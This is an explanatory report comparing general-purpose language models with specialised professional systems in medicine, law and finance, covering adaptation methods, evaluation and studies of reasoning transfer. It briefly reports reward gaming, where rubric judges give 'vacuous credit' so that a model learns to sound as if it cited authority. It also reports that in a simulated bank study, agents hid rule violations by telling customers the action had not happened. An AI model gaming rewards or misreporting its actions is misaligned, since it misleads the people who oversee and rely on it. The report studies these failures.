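# General-purpose language models and specialised professional systems: who reasons better in medicine, law and finance

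## General-purpose models, specialised systems and the ways to adapt a model

A large language model is a program that produces text one token at a time, where a token is usually a word or part of one. It estimates how likely each possible next token is given the text so far, picks one and repeats. These models typically have billions to hundreds of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, according to *LLMs4All* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a review of such models across academic disciplines. A general-purpose model, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, is trained on broad data for general use. A specialised system is a product or model for one profession, such as a research tool for lawyers.

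General-purpose models and specialised systems overlap, because most specialised products run on a general-purpose model, with sources, instructions, software or further training added by the maker. In medicine, law and finance, the practical question is therefore usually what makers must add to a general model, and how much, before it can do the profession's work.

The example from here on is a supply contract that caps the supplier's total liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. The supplier's gross negligence has ruined a production run, and the customer's lawyer wants to know whether the cap applies. That depends on which law governs the contract, since some legal systems don't enforce a cap in cases of gross negligence and others follow the contract's wording. It may also depend on an amendment the parties signed later.

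### How developers make a general-purpose model

Few developers publish their whole training procedure, but the Allen Institute for AI does. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe each stage. The larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters, was first pretrained to predict the next token on about 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. Mid-training followed, on a mix of 100 billion tokens richer in mathematics, code and question-answering. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines mid-training as any phase between pretraining and post-training that uses more specialised data but keeps some general text in the mix. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes the same order of stages, with 7.1 trillion tokens of pretraining and about 100 billion of mid-training.

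Post-training then turns a text predictor into an assistant. The Olmo team fine-tuned the model on example answers, then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. They finished with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely.

Reinforcement learning is also where most of the recent gain in reasoning came from. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, had a model write several attempts at each problem. A program compared the final answers with the correct one and gave each attempt a reward *r*. In their method, each attempt then gets an advantage relative to its group:

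$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. The reward depended only on the result and its format, not on the reasoning, yet the model began to write longer solutions and check its own steps. Its score on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But the method needs an answer that a program can check, and a program can't check a memo on a liability cap in that way. The model also needs some ability to build on. In controlled experiments, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning added real ability only where pretraining had left room for improvement and the tasks were just beyond what the model could already do.

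Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted a web corpus of 200 billion tokens by topic and found that 7.5% was on finance and business, 6.5% on health and 3.1% on crime and law. At the same rate, a corpus of 5 trillion tokens would hold about 155 billion on crime and law, far more than any lawyer reads. But web pages about health are often advertisements for products such as vitamins. *Where Does the Signal Live* (2026) reports that a filter for medical content kept under 10% of each of three large corpora, and that commercial pages diluted even the medical part. *The interplay between domain specialization and model size* (2025) reports that legal text was plentiful in another web corpus, but that the researchers had to lower the minimum score for medical and accounting text to collect the same 8.4 billion tokens.

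Averages also hide weak performance on rare facts. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) showed that a model's accuracy on a factual question depends on how many training documents are relevant to it. A fact that rarely appears in training produces few updates to the model's parameters, and more common patterns overwrite them. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, find the same pattern in law, where models do well on standard bar-exam questions but invent answers about local statutes and the procedural rules of lower courts. A general model has been trained on thousands of clauses like the liability cap and can explain what they do, but it may have learned nothing usable from a single decision in a small jurisdiction.

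### The ladder of adaptation

Domain adaptation means any change that fits a general model to one field. The steps below run from the shallowest to the deepest.

Prompting changes only the model's input. A lawyer might paste in a contract clause, name the governing law, ask for legal authorities and tell the model to flag any uncertainty. This takes a few minutes and uses a few more tokens. The model's parameters stay the same, so it can draw only on its training and the text it is given. If the lawyer leaves out an amendment to the contract, rewording the request will not supply it.

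Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a model documents when it is asked a question. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) divides the process into four steps: software cuts the documents into chunks, finds the chunks closest to the question, ranks those again by relevance, and passes the best to the model, which writes the answer. For the cap, the search might return two appeal decisions on gross negligence, which the answer can cite. RAG needs a licensed, up-to-date collection and a good search engine, but it can improve results substantially. In *Legal-R1* (2026), a small open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) averaged 27.85 on two legal benchmarks without retrieval and 55.91 with it. Training the model to search repeatedly as it reasoned raised the average to 60.28, but took about twice as many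 tokens on one of the benchmarks.

RAG can't make up for a bad search. *Legal RAG Bench* (Butler and Butler, 2026) tested three retrievers with each of two frontier models on 100 questions of Australian criminal law. Changing the retriever shifted average correctness by as much as 20 points, compared with 1.6 points for changing the model. Butler and Butler's company, Isaacus, sells the retriever that did best, which is made for law. An academic test, *CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026), found the same retriever slightly behind general ones on Canadian case law. The tests differ in kind, since Butler and Butler wrote each question to depend on one passage, whereas a Canadian query may have many relevant cases. Retrieval doesn't guarantee faithful answers either. In the Canadian test, between 8% and 29% of claims had no support in the retrieved documents.

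A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, files and a procedure. Here it would open the whole contract, look for amendments, read the governing-law clause, search the case law, add up twelve months of invoices and send the draft back for a check of its citations. It costs engineering time and more tokens per answer. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, ran four open-weight models through five harnesses on 156 cases in a simulated bank with rules modelled on EU law. One model handled 82.1% of cases correctly in its worst harness and 93.6% in its best; another varied by only 1.9 points. A reviewer step, in which the same model approved or blocked each action, cut rule violations from 9.6% to 6.4% for about 1.8 times the input tokens. Rules that required counting days failed in every harness. (A tool that counts days would presumably fix that one.)

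Results from other fields are just as uneven. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites scores for Claude Opus 4.5 of 45.9% on a coding benchmark in one harness and 55.4% in another. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long office tasks in several languages, Claude Opus 4.8's score ranged from 0.698 to 0.923 across four harnesses, while GLM-5.1's hardly changed. But *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) attributes only 0.3% of the variance in solved coding tasks to the harness, although one model used twice as many tokens per solved task in one harness as in another. The effect seems to depend on the model and the task, so a buyer can't assume it is either large or negligible.

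The remaining steps change the parameters. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples, such as a firm's past questions about liability clauses with the answers that its partners approved. The model learns the firm's format, vocabulary and usual position. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which *HPC-LLM* (2026) describes, is a cheaper version that trains small added components and freezes most of the original parameters. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that the final post-training runs for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct took about 7,000 GPU-hours, compared with 1.12 million for its base model. At $2 per GPU-hour, those final runs would cost about $14,000. The full cost of post-training is much higher, because experiments and failed runs used over 91% of the computing time in every post-training stage.

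Fine-tuning is a poor way to keep a model up to date with new decisions, and it can make the model lose earlier abilities, which is known as forgetting. Fine-tuning on a small set of examples also improves some abilities much more than others. Guo and his team fine-tuned a second model from the same base on a few thousand conversational examples. It followed instructions better than the model they had trained by reinforcement learning alone (71.7 against 46.6) but did worse on AIME (59.0 against 77.9). Adding reinforcement learning after the fine-tuning raised its AIME score to 74.0.

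Reinforcement learning against rubrics carries the reasoning recipe over to work without a single checkable answer. A rubric is a list of pass-or-fail criteria. For the cap it might be: identifies the governing law (weight 5), states correctly whether that law enforces the cap against gross negligence (5), cites an authority that supports this (3), mentions the amendment (2). With *c* as 1 for a criterion met and 0 otherwise, the reward is

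$$r = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

An answer that gets the law right but omits both the citation and the amendment earns 10/15, or 0.67. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) applied the idea to medicine and science. A language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each question from a reference answer, and these criteria served as the reward in training.

This kind of training needs good criteria and a lot of computing. Post-training the reasoning version of Olmo 3 took about 97,000 GPU-hours, nearly fourteen times as many as the plain version, mostly to generate attempts. The criteria are also the weak point. *ConRub-Med* (2026) cites a persistent gap between rubrics written by experts and those written by models. *MetaRubric* (2026) documents "vacuous credit", in which the judging model marks a criterion as met although the answer lacks the required content. Training on such a reward would teach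 a model to sound as if it had cited the relevant authority. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists this kind of gaming among the field's open problems.

Continued pretraining resumes next-token prediction on the profession's own text, such as statutes, judgments and textbooks. It suits fields whose language or sources the original corpus barely covered. Developers usually mix in general text to keep the model from forgetting what it learned earlier, as *Large Language Models Meet Legal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains. *LegalMidm* (2026), a Korean legal model, used about 0.77 billion legal tokens and 1.57 billion general ones. Continued pretraining requires access to the model's parameters, through either an open-weight model or the developer's cooperation, and some post-training has to follow. The model might then explain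 the cap in the language of the local courts, but its training data still wouldn't include a judgment from last week.

Training from scratch gives the builder control over every document the model learns from, but it is by far the most expensive step. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model took 56 days on 1,024 GPUs and cost $2.75 million, and that model is small compared with frontier models. Including experiments and failed runs, the family of two sizes took 8.34 million GPU-hours, or about $17 million at the same price. The builder still needs general text to teach the model language and ordinary reasoning, and can't train on professional documents that nobody has written. For the liability question, training from scratch adds little that the cheaper steps couldn't provide.

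### What a comparison actually tests

If a legal product beats a chatbot on the liability question, it may run on a newer model, search a better library or follow a more careful procedure, and the score alone isn't enough to identify which. If both run on the same model, the result reflects only what the maker added. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) sensibly recommends running a model in several harnesses to judge the model itself, but treating model and harness as one unit when judging a product. Butler and Butler's crossed design applies similar logic to retrievers. Most comparisons of commercial products can't test the parts separately because vendors don't let outsiders swap them.

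### Four senses of "substitute"

Someone who says that a general model can substitute for a specialised system may mean that the two are equally accurate, giving the same share of right answers. They could still differ in safety, because some errors do more harm than others. Wrongly telling the customer that the cap holds may lose a valid claim, while declining to answer loses an hour. For this reason, Huyut counts forbidden actions and needless refusals separately, and *ResidencyRL* (2026), which trains a model on simulated medical consultations, subtracts penalties for dangerous behaviour from the reward for clinical quality.

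A comparison at equal cost has to include the time a professional spends checking answers, along with licences and tokens, because an hour of checking can cancel out the savings from a cheap answer.

A system also has to be fit for its intended use. A lawyer needs citations, since a correct conclusion that nobody can verify is of little use in court. Confidentiality can rule out a model regardless of its quality. Huyut, for example, tested only open-weight models because data rules in that setting excluded foreign services. Somebody also has to be accountable for what the system did. In an exploratory part of the same study, 26% of the violations came with a message telling the customer that the action had not happened, so a supervisor who read only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal.

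### How evaluators grade answers

Exam questions are the easiest way to test a model. *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE* put US medical licensing questions to unmodified models through their public websites. Scoring is objective, but listing the possible answers makes multiple-choice questions easier. Butler and Butler make a similar complaint about LegalBench, a popular legal test that consists largely of yes-or-no questions about whether a clause contains some term. Such questions are easier than the problem facing the lawyer with the ruined production run.

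Rubrics suit open-ended work. HealthBench, a medical benchmark, uses criteria that physicians wrote for each prompt. Rubric results can be reported as a pass rate, the share of all criteria met, or as an all-pass rate, the share of tasks on which every criterion is met. If each task has ten criteria and a system meets each one 90% of the time, independently, its pass rate is 90% but its all-pass rate is about 35%. The all-pass rate is the relevant figure for a firm that wants to send work out without reading it first.

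In a blinded preference test, experts compare two answers without knowing which system wrote which. They can notice qualities that a rubric misses, but they may also reward length or polish, and they are expensive. Many evaluators therefore use an LLM judge, a language model that grades the answers. Butler and Butler report that their judge was 99% accurate in an internal review. The judge was GPT-5.2, also one of the two models tested, which could have biased the grading because earlier evidence cited by Huyut shows that models favour their own output.

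Contamination can spoil any of these. If test questions or answers were in the training data, a good score may reflect memory. Published exams are on the web, so they end up in the training data of general models, and a specialised model may have trained on questions very like the test. Ettinger and colleagues warn that when mid-training data contains the test, even meaningless rewards can appear to improve a model as much as correct ones. The test harness can also leak test material. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) relays a finding that the official example-based agent for τ-bench, a customer-service test, loaded demonstrations that overlapped with the test set. The best protection is to use private questions or questions written after the models' training ended, though a private test written by a vendor raises a different worry.

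## The claim that general models lack domain-specific reasoning

A common argument for specialised systems is that a general-purpose model may contain the facts of a profession but can't reason as its members do. If that is true, better documents won't be enough and somebody has to train the model. If it is false, much of the case for the deeper and more expensive kinds of adaptation disappears. In steps, the argument is:

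1. Broad training gives a model knowledge of many fields, including medicine, law and finance.
2. Professional work also needs the field's own way of reasoning: which authority binds, which finding changes the plan, what may be left out.
3. General training does not supply that way of reasoning.
4. So a general model needs adaptation before it can do the profession's work.

Zhang (2025) comes close to making the full claim in *Enhancing Large Language Models with Reliable Knowledge Graphs*. Zhang writes that large language models have "broad but superficial knowledge in specialized fields", lose consistency over long chains of reasoning under a field's rules, and miss that one term can mean different things in different settings. Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) go further in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, claiming that current models show "genuine reasoning depth only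 in domains like mathematics and coding". Those fields have formal structures, such as proof languages and programs, that let a computer check each step. Belova and colleagues argue that web text offers few such structures for other fields.

They propose building the structure first, often as a knowledge graph, a network of facts linked by named relations. A graph might record that the antibiotic clarithromycin blocks a liver enzyme and that the same enzyme breaks down the cholesterol drug simvastatin. Joining the two facts yields a training question about why a patient shouldn't take both drugs. They expect small models trained on many such questions to learn both to recall a field's facts and to combine them.

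Other researchers agree that general models fall short but disagree about why. Ye and colleagues blame missing domain knowledge and don't mention reasoning. *An Iterative LLM Framework for SIBT utilizing RAG-based Adaptive Weight Optimization* (2025), which describes a clinical tool, states that general models "often underperform in specialized domains such as healthcare, finance, or law", where terminology and reasoning are critical. Yet the tool uses an unmodified general model with retrieval, so a reader can accept this argument and still conclude that the simplest forms of adaptation are enough.

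The opposing view is that scale and general reasoning training supply both the knowledge and the reasoning that professional work requires. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) holds that as models grow and learn from more data, they "start capturing the underlying rules of logic". *Language and Thought* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues that language models already show strong reasoning across domains, despite systematic failures. On this view, lawyers reason much as other people do, but from premises that other people don't know. *CLaw* (2025), a benchmark of Chinese law, fits this view well. It concludes that good legal reasoning requires strong general reasoning and precise knowledge of statutes, down to the sub-paragraph and the version in force, and it adds no third requirement.

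### Where knowledge ends and reasoning begins

The survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) defines reasoning in language models as transforming given information in a structured way to reach conclusions. Belova and colleagues describe the depth of reasoning as the number of steps that depend on one another. Accuracy usually falls as the number of steps grows, because errors accumulate.

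In the liability case, the lawyer might know that an appeal court has refused to enforce such caps against gross negligence, that its decisions bind the trial court, and that a later amendment can replace a clause. The lawyer is reasoning when they use these facts and the contract to work out whether the cap fails. But the rule about which court binds which is one of those facts, and anyone can write it into a prompt, although the argument lists it as part of a way of reasoning.

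So the premise that a profession has its own way of reasoning can mean two things. It may mean ordinary inference from the profession's own rules, in which case a document or an instruction can supply whatever is missing. Or it may mean a separate skill that a model acquires only by practice in the field. Retraining makes sense mainly if there is such a skill. (Experts can't put some of their judgement into words, and that part is the hardest to supply in a prompt.)

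*Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models* (Thapa, Wu et al., 2025) tries to separate knowledge from reasoning by sorting exam questions. One knowledge-heavy question asks which test on a corneal scraping would confirm rabies. A reasoning-heavy one describes a mechanic who became short of breath while repairing a neighbour's plowing tractor, with contracted pupils, sweating and wheezing, and asks for the best treatment. The question doesn't mention poison, but the farm setting and the pupils together suggest organophosphate pesticide poisoning, which is treated with atropine.

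Researchers trained a small classifier on expert-labelled questions and applied it to eleven medical benchmarks. It classed only 32.8% of the questions as reasoning-heavy, so a high score on such tests is mostly evidence of recall. The classifier agreed with the experts' labels 81% of the time, about as often as a medical expert who labelled the same questions. But a model that used only word count reached 72%, so the "reasoning" label partly tracks length.

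The team then compared general and medical models. They also tested whether each model would correct itself when its answer began with a wrong guess and an expression of doubt, both supplied by the team.

| Model | Knowledge-heavy | Reasoning-heavy | All questions | All, after a wrong guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (general) | 77.0% | 68.9% | 74.4% | 74.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (general) | 75.3% | 64.3% | 71.7% | 68.0% |
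| GPT-4o (general) | 73.0% | 58.5% | 68.2% | 63.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (small, general) | 48.4% | 36.0% | 44.4% | 29.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with medical fine-tuning | 60.5% | 47.1% | 56.1% | 45.3% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B (small, medical) | 56.9% | 44.8% | 52.9% | 45.2% |

Every model did worse on the reasoning-heavy questions than on the others, and the gap was as large for the medical models as for the general ones. The gap alone doesn't show that general models lack medical reasoning, because the reasoning-heavy questions may be harder. The large general models beat the small medical ones on both kinds of question, but the difference in model size makes this a poor test of specialisation.

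The two middle Llama rows are more informative because they share a base model. Fine-tuning on medical reasoning traces (step-by-step worked solutions) added 12.1 points on knowledge-heavy questions and 11.1 on reasoning-heavy ones. Telling the original Llama to reason step by step, with no fine-tuning, achieved part of that gain, raising its scores to 56.9% and 40.7%. Compared with those scores, fine-tuning added 3.6 points for knowledge and 6.4 for reasoning, which is some evidence that practice in the field teaches more than facts. But DeepSeek-R1, a general model, wrote the traces, so general training had already produced whatever medical reasoning the smaller model learned from them.

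### Scoring the steps of an answer

Sorting questions doesn't reveal why a particular answer went wrong. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) scores the individual steps instead. GPT-4o first splits a model's answer into *t* steps. For each step it extracts the medical fact used, looks that fact up in textbooks and judges whether the two agree. The Knowledge Index is the share of steps that pass:

$$KI = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} k_i$$

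where *k* is 1 for a step that agrees with the textbook and 0 otherwise.

The other measure, information gain, tracks how far each step moves towards the correct answer. A separate model, an untrained Qwen2.5-7B, computes the probability *P* of the correct answer given the question and the steps so far. The researchers convert this to perplexity, which falls as the probability rises and reaches its minimum of 1 at certainty. For a correct answer of *N* tokens, perplexity in its usual form and the resulting gain are:

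$$\text{PPL}_i = P_i^{-1/N}, \qquad \Delta I = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}(\text{PPL}_{i-1} - \text{PPL}_i)$$

One case in the paper concerns hearing loss after chemotherapy, where the answer turns on which drug caused it and how that drug works. A model fine-tuned on medical examples chose carboplatin and wrongly attributed its effect to free radicals. A version with added reinforcement learning chose cisplatin, which cross-links DNA. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the correct answer starts at a perplexity of 8:

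| Step | Fine-tuned model | Perplexity | With reinforcement learning | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The symptoms fit chemotherapy damage (true) | 5 | The symptoms fit chemotherapy damage (true) | 5 |
| 2 | Carboplatin can damage hearing (true) | 4 | Cisplatin can damage hearing (true) | 3 |
| 3 | It acts through free radicals (false) | 7 | It cross-links DNA (true) | 2 |

The fine-tuned model has a Knowledge Index of 2/3, or 0.67, and an information gain of (3 + 1 − 3)/3, or 0.33. The other model has an index of 1 and a gain of (3 + 2 + 1)/3, or 2.

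The information gain has a weakness that the formula makes plain. The intermediate perplexities cancel, leaving

$$\Delta I = \frac{\text{PPL}_0 - \text{PPL}_t}{t}$$

Adding three true but unnecessary steps to the better answer would halve its gain, from 2 to 1, even though it would end just as close to the truth. The measure therefore rewards brevity as well as good reasoning. The paper reports that medical fine-tuning cut the gain from 0.39 to 0.22 and describes this as a loss of reasoning quality. But it also notes that fine-tuning added redundant steps, which could explain part of the fall.

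The main experiment compared Qwen2.5-7B with a version that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on reasoning traces, mostly from mathematics and code. Both then received the same medical fine-tuning. The plain model averaged 52.8% on five medical tests and the mathematical reasoner 38.1%. The step scores suggest that the reasoner's problem was worse medical knowledge, perhaps because the mathematical training had displaced some of it. Its Knowledge Index was 56.5, against 63.4 for the plain model, whereas its information gain was nearly the same, at 2.25 against 2.35, although one test, MedMCQA, dominates both information gain averages. The accuracy gap is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that general reasoning doesn't carry over to medicine.

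In four of the five tests, accuracy also correlated more strongly with the Knowledge Index than with information gain, which fits Ye and colleagues' diagnosis better than Belova and colleagues'. But after its medical training, the same mathematical reasoner made an error that fits the argument for specialised reasoning. It recommended fluorometholone, a steroid, without considering ketotifen, which has fewer side effects. Every fact in the answer was correct, so checking it against a textbook would not have revealed the error, which a clinician would call poor judgement.

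Knowledge and reasoning are also hard to separate in training. Reinforcement learning on medical questions rewarded only the final answer, yet it raised the Knowledge Index from 49.7 to 60.2. The researchers think the training taught the model few new facts but made it drop reasoning that relied on false ones.

### Transfer between fields

If professional reasoning is a separate skill, training in other fields should do little to improve it. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) tests such transfer most directly. It introduces Guru, a set of 92,000 problems with checkable answers in six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting a program's output without running it) and questions about tables. The team used reinforcement learning to train Qwen models of 7 and 32 billion parameters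 on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time, then tested each trained model on 13 tasks from all six domains.

The models improved at mathematics, code and science even when they trained on problems from another domain. They improved little at logic, simulation and tabular tasks unless they trained on problems of the same kind. The pattern was much the same at both model sizes. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the base models had seen a lot of mathematics, code and science in pretraining, so almost any reasoning practice could bring out what they had learned, whereas the other three domains required new learning.

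Guru contains no law or medicine. If exposure in pretraining explains the difference between domains, textbook medicine and well-known areas of law should behave like science, because web corpora hold billions of tokens on each. Local court procedure or a bank's internal rules might behave more like the puzzles. Both predictions are extrapolations from a hypothesis, because the experiment didn't vary pretraining and the two groups of domains differ in other ways, such as the form of the answers.

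Training on other domains readily improved scores on the easier mathematics and coding tests, but improved scores on the hardest ones much less. This is a problem for the view that general reasoning is sufficient, because people pay professionals for the hard cases.

Later in the study, the team trained a 32-billion-parameter model on the full Guru set and compared it with two models of the same size trained mainly on mathematics. On HiTab, a table test whose training questions were in Guru, the Guru model scored 82.0%, against 63.3% and 69.0% for the other two. On FinQA, which asks about figures in company reports and wasn't part of the training, it scored 46.1%, against 45.2% and 45.4%. Training on tables improved performance on familiar kinds of table but hardly at all on financial ones. A model that a vendor describes as trained "for finance" could likewise have improved mainly on the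 kinds of task it was trained on.

Training on all six domains together worked about as well as training on the target domain alone, and sometimes better. So, at least with six domains, a model could acquire a narrower skill without giving up breadth. Developers of general models can likewise add professional tasks to their training.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of Qwen3-14B on mathematics only. One learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions, and the other learned by reinforcement from its own attempts. The paper's tests included HeadQA, a set of health-care exam questions.

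| Test | Before training | Imitating solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| HeadQA (health care) | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the mathematics competition score by 42.7 points and the health-care score by 2.6, so transfer to medicine was real but very small. Imitation made the model better at mathematics but worse at health-care questions and following instructions. Some of the gains may come from a base model learning to put its answer in the expected form, though Cheng and colleagues took steps to limit this effect.

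The difference between the two methods helps explain why studies of transfer disagree. Imitation pushes a model towards another model's wording throughout, and Huan and colleagues found that it shifted the model's internal representations and choice of tokens much more than reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning mostly changed how often the model used connecting words such as "but" and "so". Among more than 20 published reasoning models, those trained by reinforcement also transferred better. Claims about whether "general reasoning training" helps a profession are therefore incomplete without the training method.

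Transfer may also depend on what the fields have in common. In *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on worked mathematics problems. Some of the training problems shared a topic with the target problems, such as probability. Others came from a different topic but used the same method of solution, such as counting one quantity in two ways. Sharing a method helped more than sharing a topic in all 40 comparisons. If the same holds outside mathematics, which the study did not test, practice in a field matters less than practice with the kinds of inference the field uses. Models get plenty of practice at tracing which line of a program last changed a variable, for example, which is a bit like reading a contract in light of its amendments.

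### Bar exams and tests of rationality

In *From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise*, Alsagheer, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave six existing models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 3, 1,000 questions from the multiple-choice part of the US bar exam, covering seven subjects. The same models also answered 240 items from classic psychological tests of rationality. In one test, they had to choose which of four cards to turn over to check a rule. In another, they had to judge whether Jack was more likely to be a professor or a professor who plays the piano.

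The team correlated each model's legal scores with its rationality scores. The correlations ranged from −0.11 to 0.29, and none was statistically significant. The paper concludes that legal and general reasoning are disconnected in these models.

The data are too limited to support that conclusion. The reported p-values imply only seven pairs of scores for each model, presumably one for each legal subject. With seven pairs, a correlation must exceed about 0.75 to be significant, so even a fairly strong relationship would usually go undetected. The pairing also makes little sense, because a score in torts has no connection to any particular card puzzle.

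The paper's averages allow a rough check of whether models that reason better in general also do better at law. GPT-4 scored 64.6 in law and 61.3 in rationality, Claude 2 scored 59.6 and 67.3, and Mistral, the smallest model, scored 36.5 and 31.8. Across all six models, the two averages correlate at about 0.83. Six models are too few to prove much, and larger models may simply be better at everything, but the correlation is still some evidence against the paper's subtitle. The study's observation that models often answered identical questions differently is more useful, because it matters to a professional whatever its cause.

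### Adapting a model to the field's reasoning

The most favourable evidence for training on a field's own reasoning comes from the Alan Turing Institute. *Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Lean Language Models* (Chan, Nanni and colleagues, 2025) used patient information pages on 989 medical conditions from the NHS, the UK's public health service. GPT-4o generated fictional patients' descriptions of their symptoms. The model being tested then had to name the condition and choose the next step from self-care, urgent primary care or the emergency department. Choosing the next step is close to judging "which finding changes the plan", as the argument puts it.

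DeepSeek-R1 received summaries of the five closest pages for each of 2,000 such descriptions and wrote out its reasoning. Chan and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on those traces. They compared it with s1.1, a general reasoner of the same size, also from the Qwen family, trained on about 1,000 traces, mainly in mathematics. In a single run, s1.1 scored 3 to 12 percentage points lower than the in-domain model, depending on the type of patient and the task. The gap was widest in choosing the next step for patients who described their symptoms plainly, where s1.1 was right 52% of the time and the in-domain model 64%. For these patients, s1.1 also made over 40% more dangerous errors, such as recommending primary care to someone who needed the emergency department.

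Averages over ten runs, which also include the Qwen model before any of this training, give a different impression:

| Model, with the same five pages | Correct condition | Correct next step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, no further training | 54% | 50% |
| Trained on in-domain traces | 56% | 51% |
| s1.1, trained on general traces | 49% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-R1, which wrote the in-domain traces | 56% | 51% |
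| o3-mini, a general reasoning model | 57% | 56% |

Training on in-domain traces improved on the untrained model by 2 points and 1 point. Most of the gap between the two reasoners exists because general training made s1.1 worse than its starting point, much as imitating mathematical solutions did in Huan and colleagues' experiment. Retrieval helped far more than the traces. Without the five retrieved pages, the untrained model named the right condition only 38% of the time. The in-domain model matched its teacher, and o3-mini, which had no special training for the task, chose the next step better than either.

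*Enhancing Reasoning to Adapt Large Language Models for Domain-Specific Applications* (Wen and Zhang, 2025) tests whether a general model can be adapted to semiconductor design without any training. It starts from a failure that closely matches the argument's premises. GPT-4o could give textbook definitions of chip components but could not use them. When asked to connect two vias, the small vertical links between layers of a chip, it drew the metal strip too narrow to cover them. On another attempt it drew square vias, which are difficult to make. It needed seven rounds of correction to produce a usable layout. When Wen and Zhang replaced the measurements in the prompt with a description of the engineering context, the results got worse.

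Their system, SOLOMON, uses four general models without changing their parameters. Each model produces five drafts. Another copy of one of the models then reads all 20 drafts and the error messages from running their code, and writes a final version. A person adjusts the goals through prompts. On 25 layout tasks, SOLOMON did better than each of the four models working alone, mostly because less of its code crashed. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the final reader, it also beat o1-preview, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time, in three of four categories.

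The comparison isn't quite fair, since SOLOMON had 20 drafts and an error log and the single models had neither. The result still counts against the idea that only training can close the gap between knowing something and applying it. So does the performance of o1-preview, a general model that roughly matched SOLOMON with no chip-specific adaptation and had the fewest crashes of the five models tested alone. More recently, *Agent-Orchestration in Autonomous Chip Design* (2026) describes language models as applying device physics when they choose transistor sizes, and as avoiding invalid operating conditions without a separate rule. Sizing transistors is a different task from drawing layouts, so comparing the two papers doesn't show how much models have improved.

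### What small open models can show about frontier models

Most of these experiments used open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers can start from the same base model, change only the training data or method, and attribute any difference in the results to that change. This can show that imitation damages other abilities under certain conditions, or that practice on logic puzzles teaches something that practice on mathematics doesn't. Outsiders can't run such experiments on GPT or Claude, because they have neither the parameters nor the training data.

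The size of an effect often changes with the size of the model. When Chan and colleagues trained Qwen models on general reasoning traces, the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, got worse at competition mathematics, and clear benefits appeared only from 14 billion upwards. In-domain medical traces, by contrast, gave the smallest models a large benefit and the largest a gain of 2 points. A hospital that has to run a small model on its own computers could reasonably conclude that training on medical traces is worthwhile, but the result gives little reason to expect a gain in a frontier model.

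Cheng and colleagues found a similar dependence when they counted how often at least one of *k* attempts at a problem was correct. On AIME, the 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning lost its lead over the version without that training at 64 attempts, as if training had only helped it find answers it could already reach in fewer attempts. The 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead throughout. A researcher who had tested only the smaller model might have concluded that reinforcement learning adds no new ability in mathematics.

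These studies also rely heavily on Qwen, which was the base model for Cheng, Huan and Chan and their colleagues and for *Knowledge or Reasoning?*. Cheng and colleagues cite evidence that Qwen models can improve at mathematics even when the rewards are random, and that other model families respond much less. Some of the apparent findings about reasoning may therefore be specific to Qwen.

The largest difference between these experiments and frontier models is in what "general training" includes. In the experiments it usually means mathematics, sometimes with code or science, while developers of frontier models can also include medical cases, contracts or company accounts. If a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics fails at medicine, that shows that learning mathematics doesn't automatically make a model good at medicine. It doesn't show that a frontier model lacks medical reasoning,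 because that model may well have been trained on medical material too. To find out, researchers have to compare frontier models with specialised systems on the profession's own work.

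## BloombergGPT: a model trained for finance from scratch

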